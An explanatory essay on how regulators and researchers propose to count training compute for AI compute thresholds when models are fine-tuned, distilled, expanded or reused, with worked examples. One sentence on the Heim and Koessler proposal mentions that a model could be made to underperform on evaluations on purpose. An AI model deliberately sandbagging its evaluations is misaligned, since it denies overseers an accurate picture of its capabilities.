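# How governance researchers propose to count training compute when AI models are modified

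## How training compute is measured and what a modified model inherits

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and for the largest models the count exceeds 10^26. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can calculate training compute before releasing a model, so some lawmakers have used it to decide which developers need closer oversight. Their laws set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has extra duties.

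Training compute is easy to count when one company trains one model from scratch and then stops, but few models are made this way. Developers train in stages, release the result and train it again, and other companies download models and continue training them. The count for the new training could start from zero or continue from the old total. Starting from zero lets a developer build a large model in several steps without ever crossing a compute threshold. But if the count always continues, a hobbyist who spends an afternoon adjusting a very large model is counted as having done a very large training run. A threshold therefore needs a counting rule, which could use either method or a compromise between them.

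### Two thresholds

The most important threshold for this question is in the European Union's AI Act. Under *Article 51* (European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, as of July 2026), regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as a model with systemic risk under the Act. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also decide on its own to put a model in this category, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

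Cumulative compute is the Act's own term, explained in a recital, one of the introductory passages that help lawyers interpret the articles. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, cumulative compute includes the computation used for all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital leaves open whether a model altered by a second company is still the same model, with the same running total.

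The United States had a threshold ten times higher than the European one. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). Both figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce replaced them. The order had no rule for base models or later training, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward the 10^26. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), but some of the proposals for counting modified models were designed with both the American and European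 thresholds in mind.

### What counts as a modification

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training stage, in which a model learns from broad data. All later training is post-training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions or do mathematics. Continued pre-training also trains an existing model further, but on broad data and with the same kind of objective as the original pre-training. In both cases, the starting model is called the base model.

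The terms "pre-training" and "fine-tuning" describe purposes more than mechanisms. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that both use the same basic operations and differ in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect. An observer could not tell from a log of chip activity where one ends and the other begins. That is a problem for any rule that depends on the label, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pre-training.

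Some modifications are hard to treat as "more training". In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so much of what the student learns comes from the computation used to train the teacher. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and may involve no new training. In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and then trains it further. For each of these, a regulator would have to say which earlier computation to count.

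A downstream developer modifies a model that another developer trained. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warn that such developers can add to a model's risks by improving its capabilities or compromising its safety features. Compute could be expected to track only the improvement in capabilities, and only loosely.

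Downstream training can be cheap. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the information company Thomson Reuters further trained Qwen3.5-397B, whose parameters anyone can download, for legal, tax and journalistic work. The team updated all of the model's parameters. The final training run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time. The team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips available, so the run used at most about 7,700 chip-days.

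### Two ways to estimate training compute

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, sets out its methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The one it prefers, when there is enough information, is to count the operations. For the transformer models behind today's chatbots the usual approximation is:

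training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The factor of six counts operations per parameter for each token: roughly two to process the token (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the developer runs through the same dataset several times, every pass counts toward the total.

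For models that use only some of their parameters to process each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, has 397 billion parameters but activates about 17 billion per token, so using the total would overstate its compute more than twentyfold.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

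Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a given number format, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Developers rarely publish the exact number, and assuming 50% instead of 30% raises the compute estimate by a factor of 1.7. This uncertainty is the main reason Epoch prefers to count operations.

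Meta's Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, is one of the few for which both calculations are possible. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, uses it as a worked example. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens in a single pass. The estimate from parameters and tokens is therefore 6 × (7×10^10) × (2×10^12) = 8.4×10^23 FLOP. For the hardware estimate, training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each with a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, that gives about 7.7×10^23 FLOP.

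The two estimates differ by about 9%, and assuming a utilisation of 43.5% instead of 40% would close the gap. This is good agreement by the standards of the field. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission, recommends asking developers for both estimates and says they usually differ by no more than a factor of two.

When a developer discloses neither the architecture nor the hardware, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's scores. This is a reasonable last resort for comparing a model with its peers, but it seems a poor way to measure a modification. A small amount of well-chosen fine-tuning can raise scores by far more than its compute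 would suggest, so the curve would overestimate the compute the developer used.

Epoch grades its entries by uncertainty, and each grade has a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. A "confident" entry could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about 31. Epoch's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training, is graded speculative. A developer with its own logs can be far more precise, but anyone checking its figure from outside probably cannot.

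### How Epoch records a derived model

Like lawmakers, people who maintain a database of models must decide how much compute to attribute to a model built from another model. Epoch's training compute field gives the total for the finished model, including the compute of any pre-trained base model. Separate columns list the fine-tuning compute and name the base model. Epoch counts training as fine-tuning if the developers call it that, or if they clearly took a pre-trained model and trained it in a distinct phase, so the fine-tuning column can include continued pre-training.

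Epoch AI counts training time differently. If a developer starts from a previously published model, Epoch AI leaves out the time spent training that base model. A derived model's entry can therefore include the base model's compute but not its training time. Dividing the compute by the time would then overstate the training speed, though neither convention is wrong.

The larger difficulty is missing data. A rule based on the size of a modification requires knowing how much compute the modification used, and the public record mostly lacks that figure. In late November 2026 the database held 3,731 models. It listed training compute for 1,429 of them and a base model for 709, but fine-tuning compute for only 260, or 7%. Even if all 260 were among the models with a named base, nearly two thirds of the known derivatives would have no fine-tuning compute figure.

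### Adding up compute and counting models

Epoch treats derived models quite differently when it forecasts how many models will pass various thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. Notable models are, roughly, those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically significant or the best of their time.

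Epoch's forecast counts distinct training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 and then post-trained it to make a reasoning model called R1. The forecast counts the two as one model because there may be a great many post-trained variants, and they are hard to track. Epoch concedes that some variants could be significant in their own right, and that a regulator might count more models than Epoch does.

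The forecast and the database illustrate two independent decisions. The first is how much compute to attribute to a modified model. Under the database's convention, R1's entry includes V3's compute as well as its own. The second is whether to count the modified model as a separate model. In the forecast, R1 is counted as part of V3. A regulator could add the compute together and then treat the result either as a new version of the old model, for which the original developer is responsible, or as a new model, for which a new company is responsible. The total in FLOP would be the same either way, but the number of regulated models and companies would differ.

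Iyngkarran Kumar ran into this while working on another forecast during a fellowship at GovAI. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They warn that the rules could apply to companies that modify models as well as to the original developers. Their analysis does not account for such adaptations, so the true number of affected models could be higher. (Other considerations push the number down: the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, for example.)

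Their example is a company that wraps a model in additional software before offering it to users. The software adds no training compute, so no method of counting FLOP would detect it. Whether the wrapped model counts as another regulated model depends entirely on how the regulator defines a model.

### An example model

Suppose a company trains a base model with 9×10^24 FLOP, and another company then trains it further with 2×10^24 FLOP. Under the first formula, these figures would fit a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens and then on another 3.3 trillion. The second company's training alone uses around two and a half times the entire training compute of Llama 2 70B.

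Neither company has crossed the EU's threshold by itself, but together they have used 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is just over it. The modification used compute equal to 22% of the base model's, or 18% of the total. A rule that exempts modifications below a 20% share would therefore exempt this one only if the share were measured against the total.

The margin is also small compared with the measurement error. If the two methods differed here by as much as they do for Llama 2 70B, a total of 1.1×10^25 by operation counting would be about 1.01×10^25 by the hardware method. If an outsider estimated the base model's compute at 9×10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 3×10^24 to 2.7×10^25, even at Epoch's best grade. At the upper end, the base model would be well over the threshold before the second company modified it.

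In Epoch's database, the example model would have 1.1×10^25 FLOP in the training compute column and 2×10^24 in the fine-tuning column, and its training time would cover only the second company's work. Epoch adopted these conventions to keep its data consistent for research on trends in AI. They are not a legal proposal, and an entry above 10^25 FLOP does not imply that Epoch thinks either company should have regulatory duties.

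## The 2024 case for counting pre-training alone

In a version of *Training Compute Thresholds* dated August 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed that regulators count only the compute used in pre-training, a simpler rule than the one in Epoch AI's database. The 2025 report by Erben and colleagues has the same main title and also includes Heim as an author, but it recommends counting everything by default.

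### A filter before closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold as an initial filter that selects a small group of models worth examining. Exceeding the threshold does not show that a model is dangerous, but the model then gets closer attention, including evaluations of what it can do. The results help determine which safety measures its developer must take.

Compute suits this role because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without learning much about the model's design. A regulator can learn more about risk from evaluations, but they are expensive and unstandardised, and they cannot be run until there is a model to test. A developer could also make its model underperform on them on purpose. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute first and evaluations second.

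A rough filter is acceptable if it is easy to apply and seldom misses a model that matters. Heim's earlier version, written alone in April 2024, says that a high count indicates only that a lot of work went into a system and that more caution is due. He compares it to laws that classify cars by weight. On this view, a regulator can ignore some compute as long as the compute it does count still picks out the right models.

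### The reasons for leaving post-training out

Heim and Koessler give three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and model performance, describe pre-training compute. Fine-tuning uses comparatively little compute, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14%, apart from one robotics case near 200%. Re-measuring every version of a model would be impractical, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

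Counting pre-training alone departs from Recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in cumulative compute. In April, Heim had called measuring every use of compute complicated and not feasible.

The scaling-law argument is a good reason not to add pre-training and post-training compute together. As pre-training compute rises, a model's errors in predicting unseen text fall along a fairly smooth curve. Heim noted in April that the existing curves for language models covered neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its outputs. One FLOP of post-training could improve capabilities much more than one FLOP of pre-training, so it is unclear what their sum would measure. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that a raw sum could become an increasingly poor proxy for capabilities.

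But the same warning applies more strongly to a rule that ignores post-training. Epoch AI argues that if post-training continues to deliver more capability per FLOP, a future model could use a fraction of the threshold compute and still far exceed the capabilities the threshold was intended to capture. Without the missing scaling laws, nobody knows how much weight post-training should have, but this uncertainty is a weak argument for giving it no weight.

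One way to assign a weight is to use "effective compute", which adjusts the count for improvements in efficiency. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now because researchers have not agreed which measure of performance to use or when in a model's life to apply it, and developers would not know the result before training. Publishing the figures could also reveal a company's technical progress to its competitors. They prefer that the first filter be a crude number that everyone can calculate.

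The argument about size depends on how close a model is to the threshold. The example's base model took 9×10^24 FLOP to train. Fine-tuning it with another 1% of that compute would bring the total to 9.09×10^24, a change well within the usual measurement error, but another 14% would bring it to 1.03×10^25, just over the EU's threshold.

The percentages also reflect what developers were doing at the time. In April, the largest case Heim knew of was about 10%, so the known maximum had risen by August. The rule sets no limit on post-training, so a developer that used twice as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, as in the robotics case, would still report only the pre-training compute. Developers have since put far more compute into training models to reason, and Erben and colleagues say their own advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

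A developer near the threshold could also do less pre-training and more post-training. According to Heim, one advantage of compute as a metric is that developers can hardly reduce it without making the model less capable. That is less true if post-training doesn't count.

The practical objection is strong for small modifications, because companies that sell access to models often let customers fine-tune them. Heim pointed out in April that if fine-tuning counted, the American executive order could require a report on every fine-tuned model, and perhaps new safety testing for each. He accepted that some fine-tuned models might deserve extra reporting, but wanted to select them by their training data or capabilities.

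The objection is much weaker for large modifications. Few companies can use 2×10^24 FLOP for further training, and one that does will know the figure because it will have planned and paid for the run. A minimum size, such as the 15% rule from early 2025, would exempt only small modifications.

### Large gains from little compute

Heim and Koessler accept that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, arrived at figures of this size by reviewing published results. For each enhancement, they estimated how much training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one. Dividing that amount by the compute used to train the original model gives the "compute-equivalent gain".

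Toolformer, one of their cases, is a version of the language model GPT-J that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. GPT-J took about 1.5×10^22 FLOP to train, and the fine-tuning took about 10^19, less than a thousandth as much. Yet on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, Toolformer outscored GPT-3, which took 20 times as much compute to train as GPT-J. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation.

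Most of the gains in the review were above 5, and some were above 20. The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the original researchers may have chosen tests that favored their methods. Many of the gains are also narrow. For example, a calculator could give a model a 20-fold gain on arithmetic without making it 20-fold better in general.

Counting the fine-tuning would hardly help a regulator here. With the extra 10^19 FLOP, Toolformer's total is still about 1.5×10^22, a twentieth of GPT-3's. Some enhancements involve no training. Prompting a model to reason step by step, for example, gave a gain of about 9 on two sets of mathematics problems. This supports Heim and Koessler's position better than the small size of fine-tuning does, because no method of adding up training compute will reflect improvements made without training.

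They propose allowing for enhancements both when setting the threshold and when evaluating models. The threshold would include a safety buffer. Suppose regulators worry about capabilities that would take 10^26 FLOP without enhancements. To allow for a 5-fold gain, they would set the threshold at 2×10^25 FLOP, and the example model would be under it even after the second company's training. To allow for a 20-fold gain, they would set it at 5×10^24 FLOP. The base model would then be over the threshold from the start, so nobody would need to count the later training. However, the larger buffer would require regulators and developers to examine many more models.

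Heim argued in April that the existing thresholds already included some of this allowance. He said the 10^25 threshold reflects a judgement about models such as GPT-4 as people used them, with their post-training. That judgement covers the enhancements known at the time, but developers keep finding new ones. Heim expected these to have limits, and doubted that post-training alone could match several orders of magnitude more compute.

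Heim and Koessler recommend repeating evaluations periodically and for new model families, rather than for every fine-tuned version. Davidson and colleagues suggest testing models with the best available enhancements, treating the result as a lower bound, and setting a low bar for concern. They cite Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time.

These precautions work only for models above the threshold. If a base model is below it, the threshold never triggers an evaluation, however much another company improves the model. Even when a model is above the threshold, its original developer may not know what others have done with a downloaded copy. Davidson and colleagues concluded that rules focused on large training runs need to be extended to cover post-training enhancements and deployment.

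### Does continued pre-training count?

Heim and Koessler would count the compute of "the final large training run" and do not mention continued pre-training, so their rule can be read in two ways.

If pre-training means any training on broad data with the usual objective, then continued pre-training counts. Provided the second company used broad data, the example model's training compute would be 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold. With a narrow dataset, the same 2×10^24 FLOP would be fine-tuning, and the count would stay at 9×10^24.

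If the rule means a single run, the count is either 9×10^24 for the original run or 2×10^24 for the later one, depending on which is "final". The model is under the threshold in both cases.

Heim's April version also leaves unclear whether continued pre-training counts. It recommends measuring "pre-training" compute, and when comparing the sizes of the stages it excludes, it mentions only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning. The reasons for excluding those stages apply poorly to continued pre-training, which resembles the training that scaling laws describe, can be very large, and is unlikely to be repeated for every customer. Counting it therefore seems more consistent with the paper's reasoning, though neither version states this.

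Heim also wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* with Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Winter. They use "training compute" to mean the compute used in the final pre-training run, excluding earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. "Final" seems to distinguish the run that produced the model from the test runs before it. A base model's pre-training is not a test run, because the new model starts from the base model's parameters, but they do not say how to count a second large run.

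The article presents this as the usual definition but acknowledges that there is no agreed standard. It notes the AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as exceptions. Under that bill, using more than 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model, while using fewer would have created a "derivative". The second company in the example uses a fifteenth of that amount for its training. The article estimates that enhancements could produce a 5- to 30-fold gain and suggests a safety buffer. It leaves some questions for later research, including whether post-training should have a separate threshold.

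### The Frontier Model Forum's measuring principles

Heim and Koessler recommend following the principles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* for the details of measurement. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes the Forum as a collaboration between major technology companies that represents industry interests. Companies that may be subject to compute thresholds therefore help define how compute is measured.

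The Forum counts every numerical operation equally, whatever its precision. It leaves out calculations that developers repeat only to save memory, and it accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. It also excludes discarded versions and branches of a model, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly include information from them.

The Frontier Model Forum counts components as one model only if the developer has trained them together, at least in part. If a developer combines several separately trained models and then trains the result further, the Forum counts all of the computation. A chatbot and a separate safety filter count as two models if they have never been trained together. The principle does not clearly cover models that are merged without further training.

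When several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months. This weakens Heim and Koessler's practical objection to counting post-training, because a regulator could include fine-tuning in the count and still limit the number of reports.

However, the developer has a lot of freedom in choosing the best variant and may rely on its own overall assessment. The Forum acknowledges that variants can have different kinds of capabilities, so the best one overall may not be the most dangerous in a field such as biology. The principle is also easiest to apply when one company makes all the variants. It does not specify who would compare them when downstream developers make their own.

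Casper and colleagues object that leaving out discarded branches and counting only end-to-end training would let developers omit substantial parts of their work. They are most concerned about distillation, because a developer could train a student model without counting the teacher's training. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which learned partly from R1 while its widely quoted budget of $6 million excluded R1's training. (DeepSeek also built R1 on V3, so each model contributed to the other.)

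The Forum's case for ignoring discarded branches is reasonable for a filter meant to predict capabilities, since an abandoned experiment may add little to the finished model. The Forum does not discuss teacher models. Leaving out their compute would be much harder to justify, because a student model acquires some of its teacher's capabilities.

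## Early 2025 proposals to count large modifications and reused models

If only pre-training counts, a developer can keep a base model just under a compute threshold and do the rest of the training later. Pistillo and Villalobos call this a legal loophole. In their scenario, a developer wants a better model without the duties that come with training a large one from scratch, so it trains an existing model further on general-purpose data. The original training and the further training each use less compute than the threshold, but their total exceeds it.

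Pistillo and Villalobos thought Recital 111 had probably closed this gap in the EU, though they were unsure whether it counted all fine-tuning or only a significant amount. They therefore wrote their main recommendation for the US executive order, which has since been revoked, but the same question applies to any compute threshold.

### California's fine-tuning rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, had a rule for fine-tuning but left this gap open. Under the bill, a model would have been "covered" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations would have created another covered model only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. The company doing the fine-tuning would then have become a developer under the bill and would have needed a safety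 protocol and a way to shut the model down.

The original developer kept some responsibility for smaller modifications. Its protocol had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, and it had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks. (The drafting was odd here. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative.)

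The bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a covered model or its derivative. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning would apparently not have counted if the base model was below 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the example model used ten times as much compute, with 9×10^25 FLOP for the base model and 2×10^25 for the further training. The total would be 1.1×10^26 FLOP, but the fine-tuning clause would not have applied, however much compute the further training used, because the base model was not covered.

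California's later law, SB 53, dropped this condition. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law's 10^26 threshold counts compute from pre-training and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

### The 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos advised against making the American order's threshold cumulative, as the EU had done, although that would have been the simplest fix. Part of their objection was the practical one that Heim and Koessler had given. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, and proposed drawing the line at the smallest amount of compute that detectably improves a model.

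Their numbers come from the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of scaling laws from DeepMind. They assume that test loss, a model's error on unseen text, falls as compute rises, in this proportion:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.15)

The loss varies by about 1% from chance alone, so they require a fall of about 2% to be 95% confident that the model has improved. Reducing the loss to 98% of its old value means multiplying compute by:

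0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

They round this 14.4% increase up to 15% to avoid false positives. Fine-tuning compute would count toward the threshold only if it exceeded 15% of the compute used to train the model.

The result is sensitive to the size of the gain. By the same formula, a 1% fall in loss takes about 7% more compute, and a 3% fall takes 22.5%. The formula probably understates the compute needed. Chinchilla's fitted curve includes a constant for the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, and the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the loss above it. Since the constant makes up most of a large model's loss, a 2% fall in the total would take far more than 14.4% extra compute. The curve also assumes that developers increase parameters and data together, whereas further training usually adds data to a model of fixed size.

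It is doubtful that a result about pre-training loss carries over to narrow fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos plot test scores for Bloomz and Flan, which were fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Minerva, which was fine-tuned on mathematics. Fine-tuning each model took less than 10% of its original training compute, yet fine-tuning can make a large difference on narrow tasks. In a footnote, they mention a method called UL2R, which can drastically improve a model's performance for 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute. None of this compute would count, but a company that used 20% of the original training compute to fine-tune a model on court judgments would have to count it, even if the model improved only at law.

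The 15% rule fits continued pre-training much better, which is what the loophole involves. It is a reasonable test for disguised retraining, but it probably would not detect the most dangerous modifications.

Separate rounds of fine-tuning count together, so a developer who trains in three rounds of 6% has used 18% and is over the 15% limit. The proposal does not specify whether rounds by different companies also add up. If they do, the company that takes the total over the limit needs to know how much compute the earlier ones used, and developers rarely publish that.

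### Applying the rule

In the example model, the second company used 22% as much compute as went into the base model, so its training counts and the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote the rule for the American threshold, and this total is about a ninth of that. Under the same rule, the model would slightly exceed the EU's threshold.

If the second company had instead used 1.2×10^24 FLOP, or 13% of the original compute, the count would have stayed at 9×10^24 even though the true total was 1.02×10^25. The rule lets a model exceed a threshold by up to 15% in this way. That seems tolerable, since two good-faith estimates of the same training run can differ by a factor of two.

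The paper's example of the rule appears to be wrong. It says that models developed with 1.5×10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. But adding 15% to such a model gives only 1.7×10^25, about a sixth of the threshold. A 15% modification reaches 10^26 only if the base model used about 8.7×10^25. A developer starting from 1.5×10^25 would need to add 8.5×10^25, more than five times the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos may have taken 15% of the threshold, which is 1.5×10^25, instead of 15% of the base model's compute.

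They also use the 1.5×10^25 figure to argue that enforcement would be practical, since fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained models above it. Correcting the arithmetic does not weaken that argument. Under this rule, a modification must use at least 1.3×10^25 FLOP to take a model from below 10^26 FLOP to above it. A smaller base model would need more added compute to reach 10^26, and a larger one would have a higher 15% minimum. At their estimate of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the cheapest modification that could take a model over the threshold would cost about $13 million, which few small organisations can afford.

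### How much compute does distillation save?

Counting only a student model's training compute works poorly for distillation because it leaves out the teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student below the threshold.

They propose either regulating the student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, which they estimate at up to about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would set the threshold for these models at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 FLOP in the US.

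New York briefly adopted something like the first remedy. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the state's RAISE Act originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but legislators removed this provision when they amended the act.

The factor of 10 rests partly on comparisons between students and their teachers. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on outputs from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. But a small model takes less compute to train than a large one even without distillation, and is usually less capable. Measuring the compute saved by distillation requires comparing the student with a model that reached the same performance without a teacher.

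In Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), Matthew Barnett gives the right measure of the benefit of reusing a model. It is the ratio A/C, where A (adjusted compute) is the compute a developer would need to reach the new model's performance by training from scratch, and C is the compute the developer actually used. If A/C is 1, reusing the old model saved no compute.

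Pistillo and Villalobos quote this definition and report a result that fits it. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. A/C is therefore 1/0.4, or 2.5, a quarter of the saving they recommend allowing for.

The difference could decide whether a model is regulated. For example, a student trained with 2×10^24 FLOP, a tenth of its teacher's 2×10^25, might perform like a model trained from scratch with 5×10^24. Distillation would then have reduced the compute needed for that performance by only a factor of 2.5. The student would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the threshold were divided by 10, to 10^24, but below it if the threshold were divided by 2.5, to 4×10^24.

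The evidence for a factor of 10 is better in reinforcement learning. In a technique called kickstarting, trained agents help a new agent learn. The new agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Another technique, reincarnation, used 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. I don't think these results justify the same factor for language models.

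Barnett himself found that reuse helps only modestly. He assumes that each year's training run uses r times as much compute as the last, and that a fraction α of the previous model's adjusted compute carries over:

A_n = C_n + α × A_(n−1)

After many years, A/C approaches r/(r − α). If compute grows 4.2-fold a year (r = 4.2) and everything carries over (α = 1), the ratio is about 1.3. The old model contributes little because the new run is much bigger.

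However, a developer who wants to avoid a threshold would do the opposite and train a small student from a large teacher. If the teacher used ten times the student's compute and half of that carries over, the same equation gives an A/C of 6. Barnett's measure is therefore useful to regulators, but his reassuring conclusion doesn't apply to this case.

Adjusted compute also supports adding a base model's compute to the total. If all of the base model's training carries over, the example model has an adjusted compute of 1.1×10^25 FLOP, 5.5 times the compute the second company used.

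### Model expansion and extra computation in use

For model expansion, Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of 20–76%. Most of these figures come from comparing an enlarged model with one trained from scratch to similar performance, so they are closer to what Barnett's ratio measures. A saving of 20% corresponds to an A/C of 1.25, and a saving of 76% to about 4.2. One method saved 76% on an image model but 39% on the language model BERT-Base, and another saved 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. These models are tiny by current standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

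They suggest a threshold of 5×10^24 FLOP for expanded models in the EU and 5×10^25 in the United States, or 2×10^24 and 2×10^25 to be cautious. It is unclear whether a regulator should apply these thresholds to the new training compute alone or to the total. Using the total would partly count the same benefit twice, since the thresholds are already set lower to account for what the expanded model inherits.

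If the second company in the example had enlarged the base model before training it, its own 2×10^24 FLOP would be well below the main proposed threshold and exactly at the cautious one. The total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP would exceed even the ordinary EU threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos would make a similar allowance for models that use unusually large amounts of compute to answer each request. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. A company could make this change to someone else's model without training it. But Pistillo and Villalobos expect this loophole to be less appealing because the company would pay for the extra compute every time someone used the model.

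### Compute that someone else paid for

Casper and colleagues base their count on the developer's activities instead of the model's performance. Their first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses in the project, including compute for creating data and training its own teacher model. The count also includes evaluations and versions that the developer trained and then rejected, so it is broader than a count of everything upstream of the final system.

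The proposals count other people's compute when the developer benefits from it through purchases, partnerships or queries to another company's model. They exclude the compute behind openly available models and datasets that the developer gets for free, partly because it is often impossible to find out how much was used. These models and datasets are also a baseline that takes no effort to reach, since anyone can already use them.

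Under this principle, the example model's total depends on how the two companies are related. If the second company downloaded the base model for free, it counts only its own 2×10^24 FLOP, which is far below the EU's threshold. If it developed the model in a formal partnership with the first company, the two are a single developer and the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, even though the model could be identical in both cases. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what a company has added to the capabilities already available, but the total is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

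The exemption could also let a developer openly release a half-trained model, download it again and start the count from zero. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count the compute used to train any model the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. A developer could wait longer, but its competitors would have access to the half-trained model in the meantime.

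For distillation, a free, open teacher model would be exempt. If the developer pays to query a closed model, the principle seems to count the compute used to answer the queries, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student's total could therefore be low even if its teacher was far above the threshold. Casper and colleagues recommend a separate cost threshold, which would help when a developer knows what it paid for a service but not how much compute the provider used.

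They would also let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developers can justify the exclusion in an itemised report that others can audit. This answers part of Pistillo and Villalobos's objection to counting all fine-tuning. They make no recommendation for open models that already exceed a threshold before someone modifies them, but note that a secondary threshold like SB 1047's might appeal to regulators.

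### Who should have the duties

Williams and colleagues at GovAI ask which company should be responsible for the risks of a modified model. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and legal duties for the original, or upstream, developer, which would have to consider how others might modify its model and put safeguards in place where feasible. They would add duties for the downstream developers who modify the model only if these measures prove inadequate, and then only for a small group.

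Their main concern is the number of downstream developers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Many downstream developers are small, and some know too little about the original model to assess its risks. But upstream developers can't foresee every modification, and they have little control over a model once they release it openly. A regulator with no power over downstream developers could not intervene directly if one made a model dangerous.

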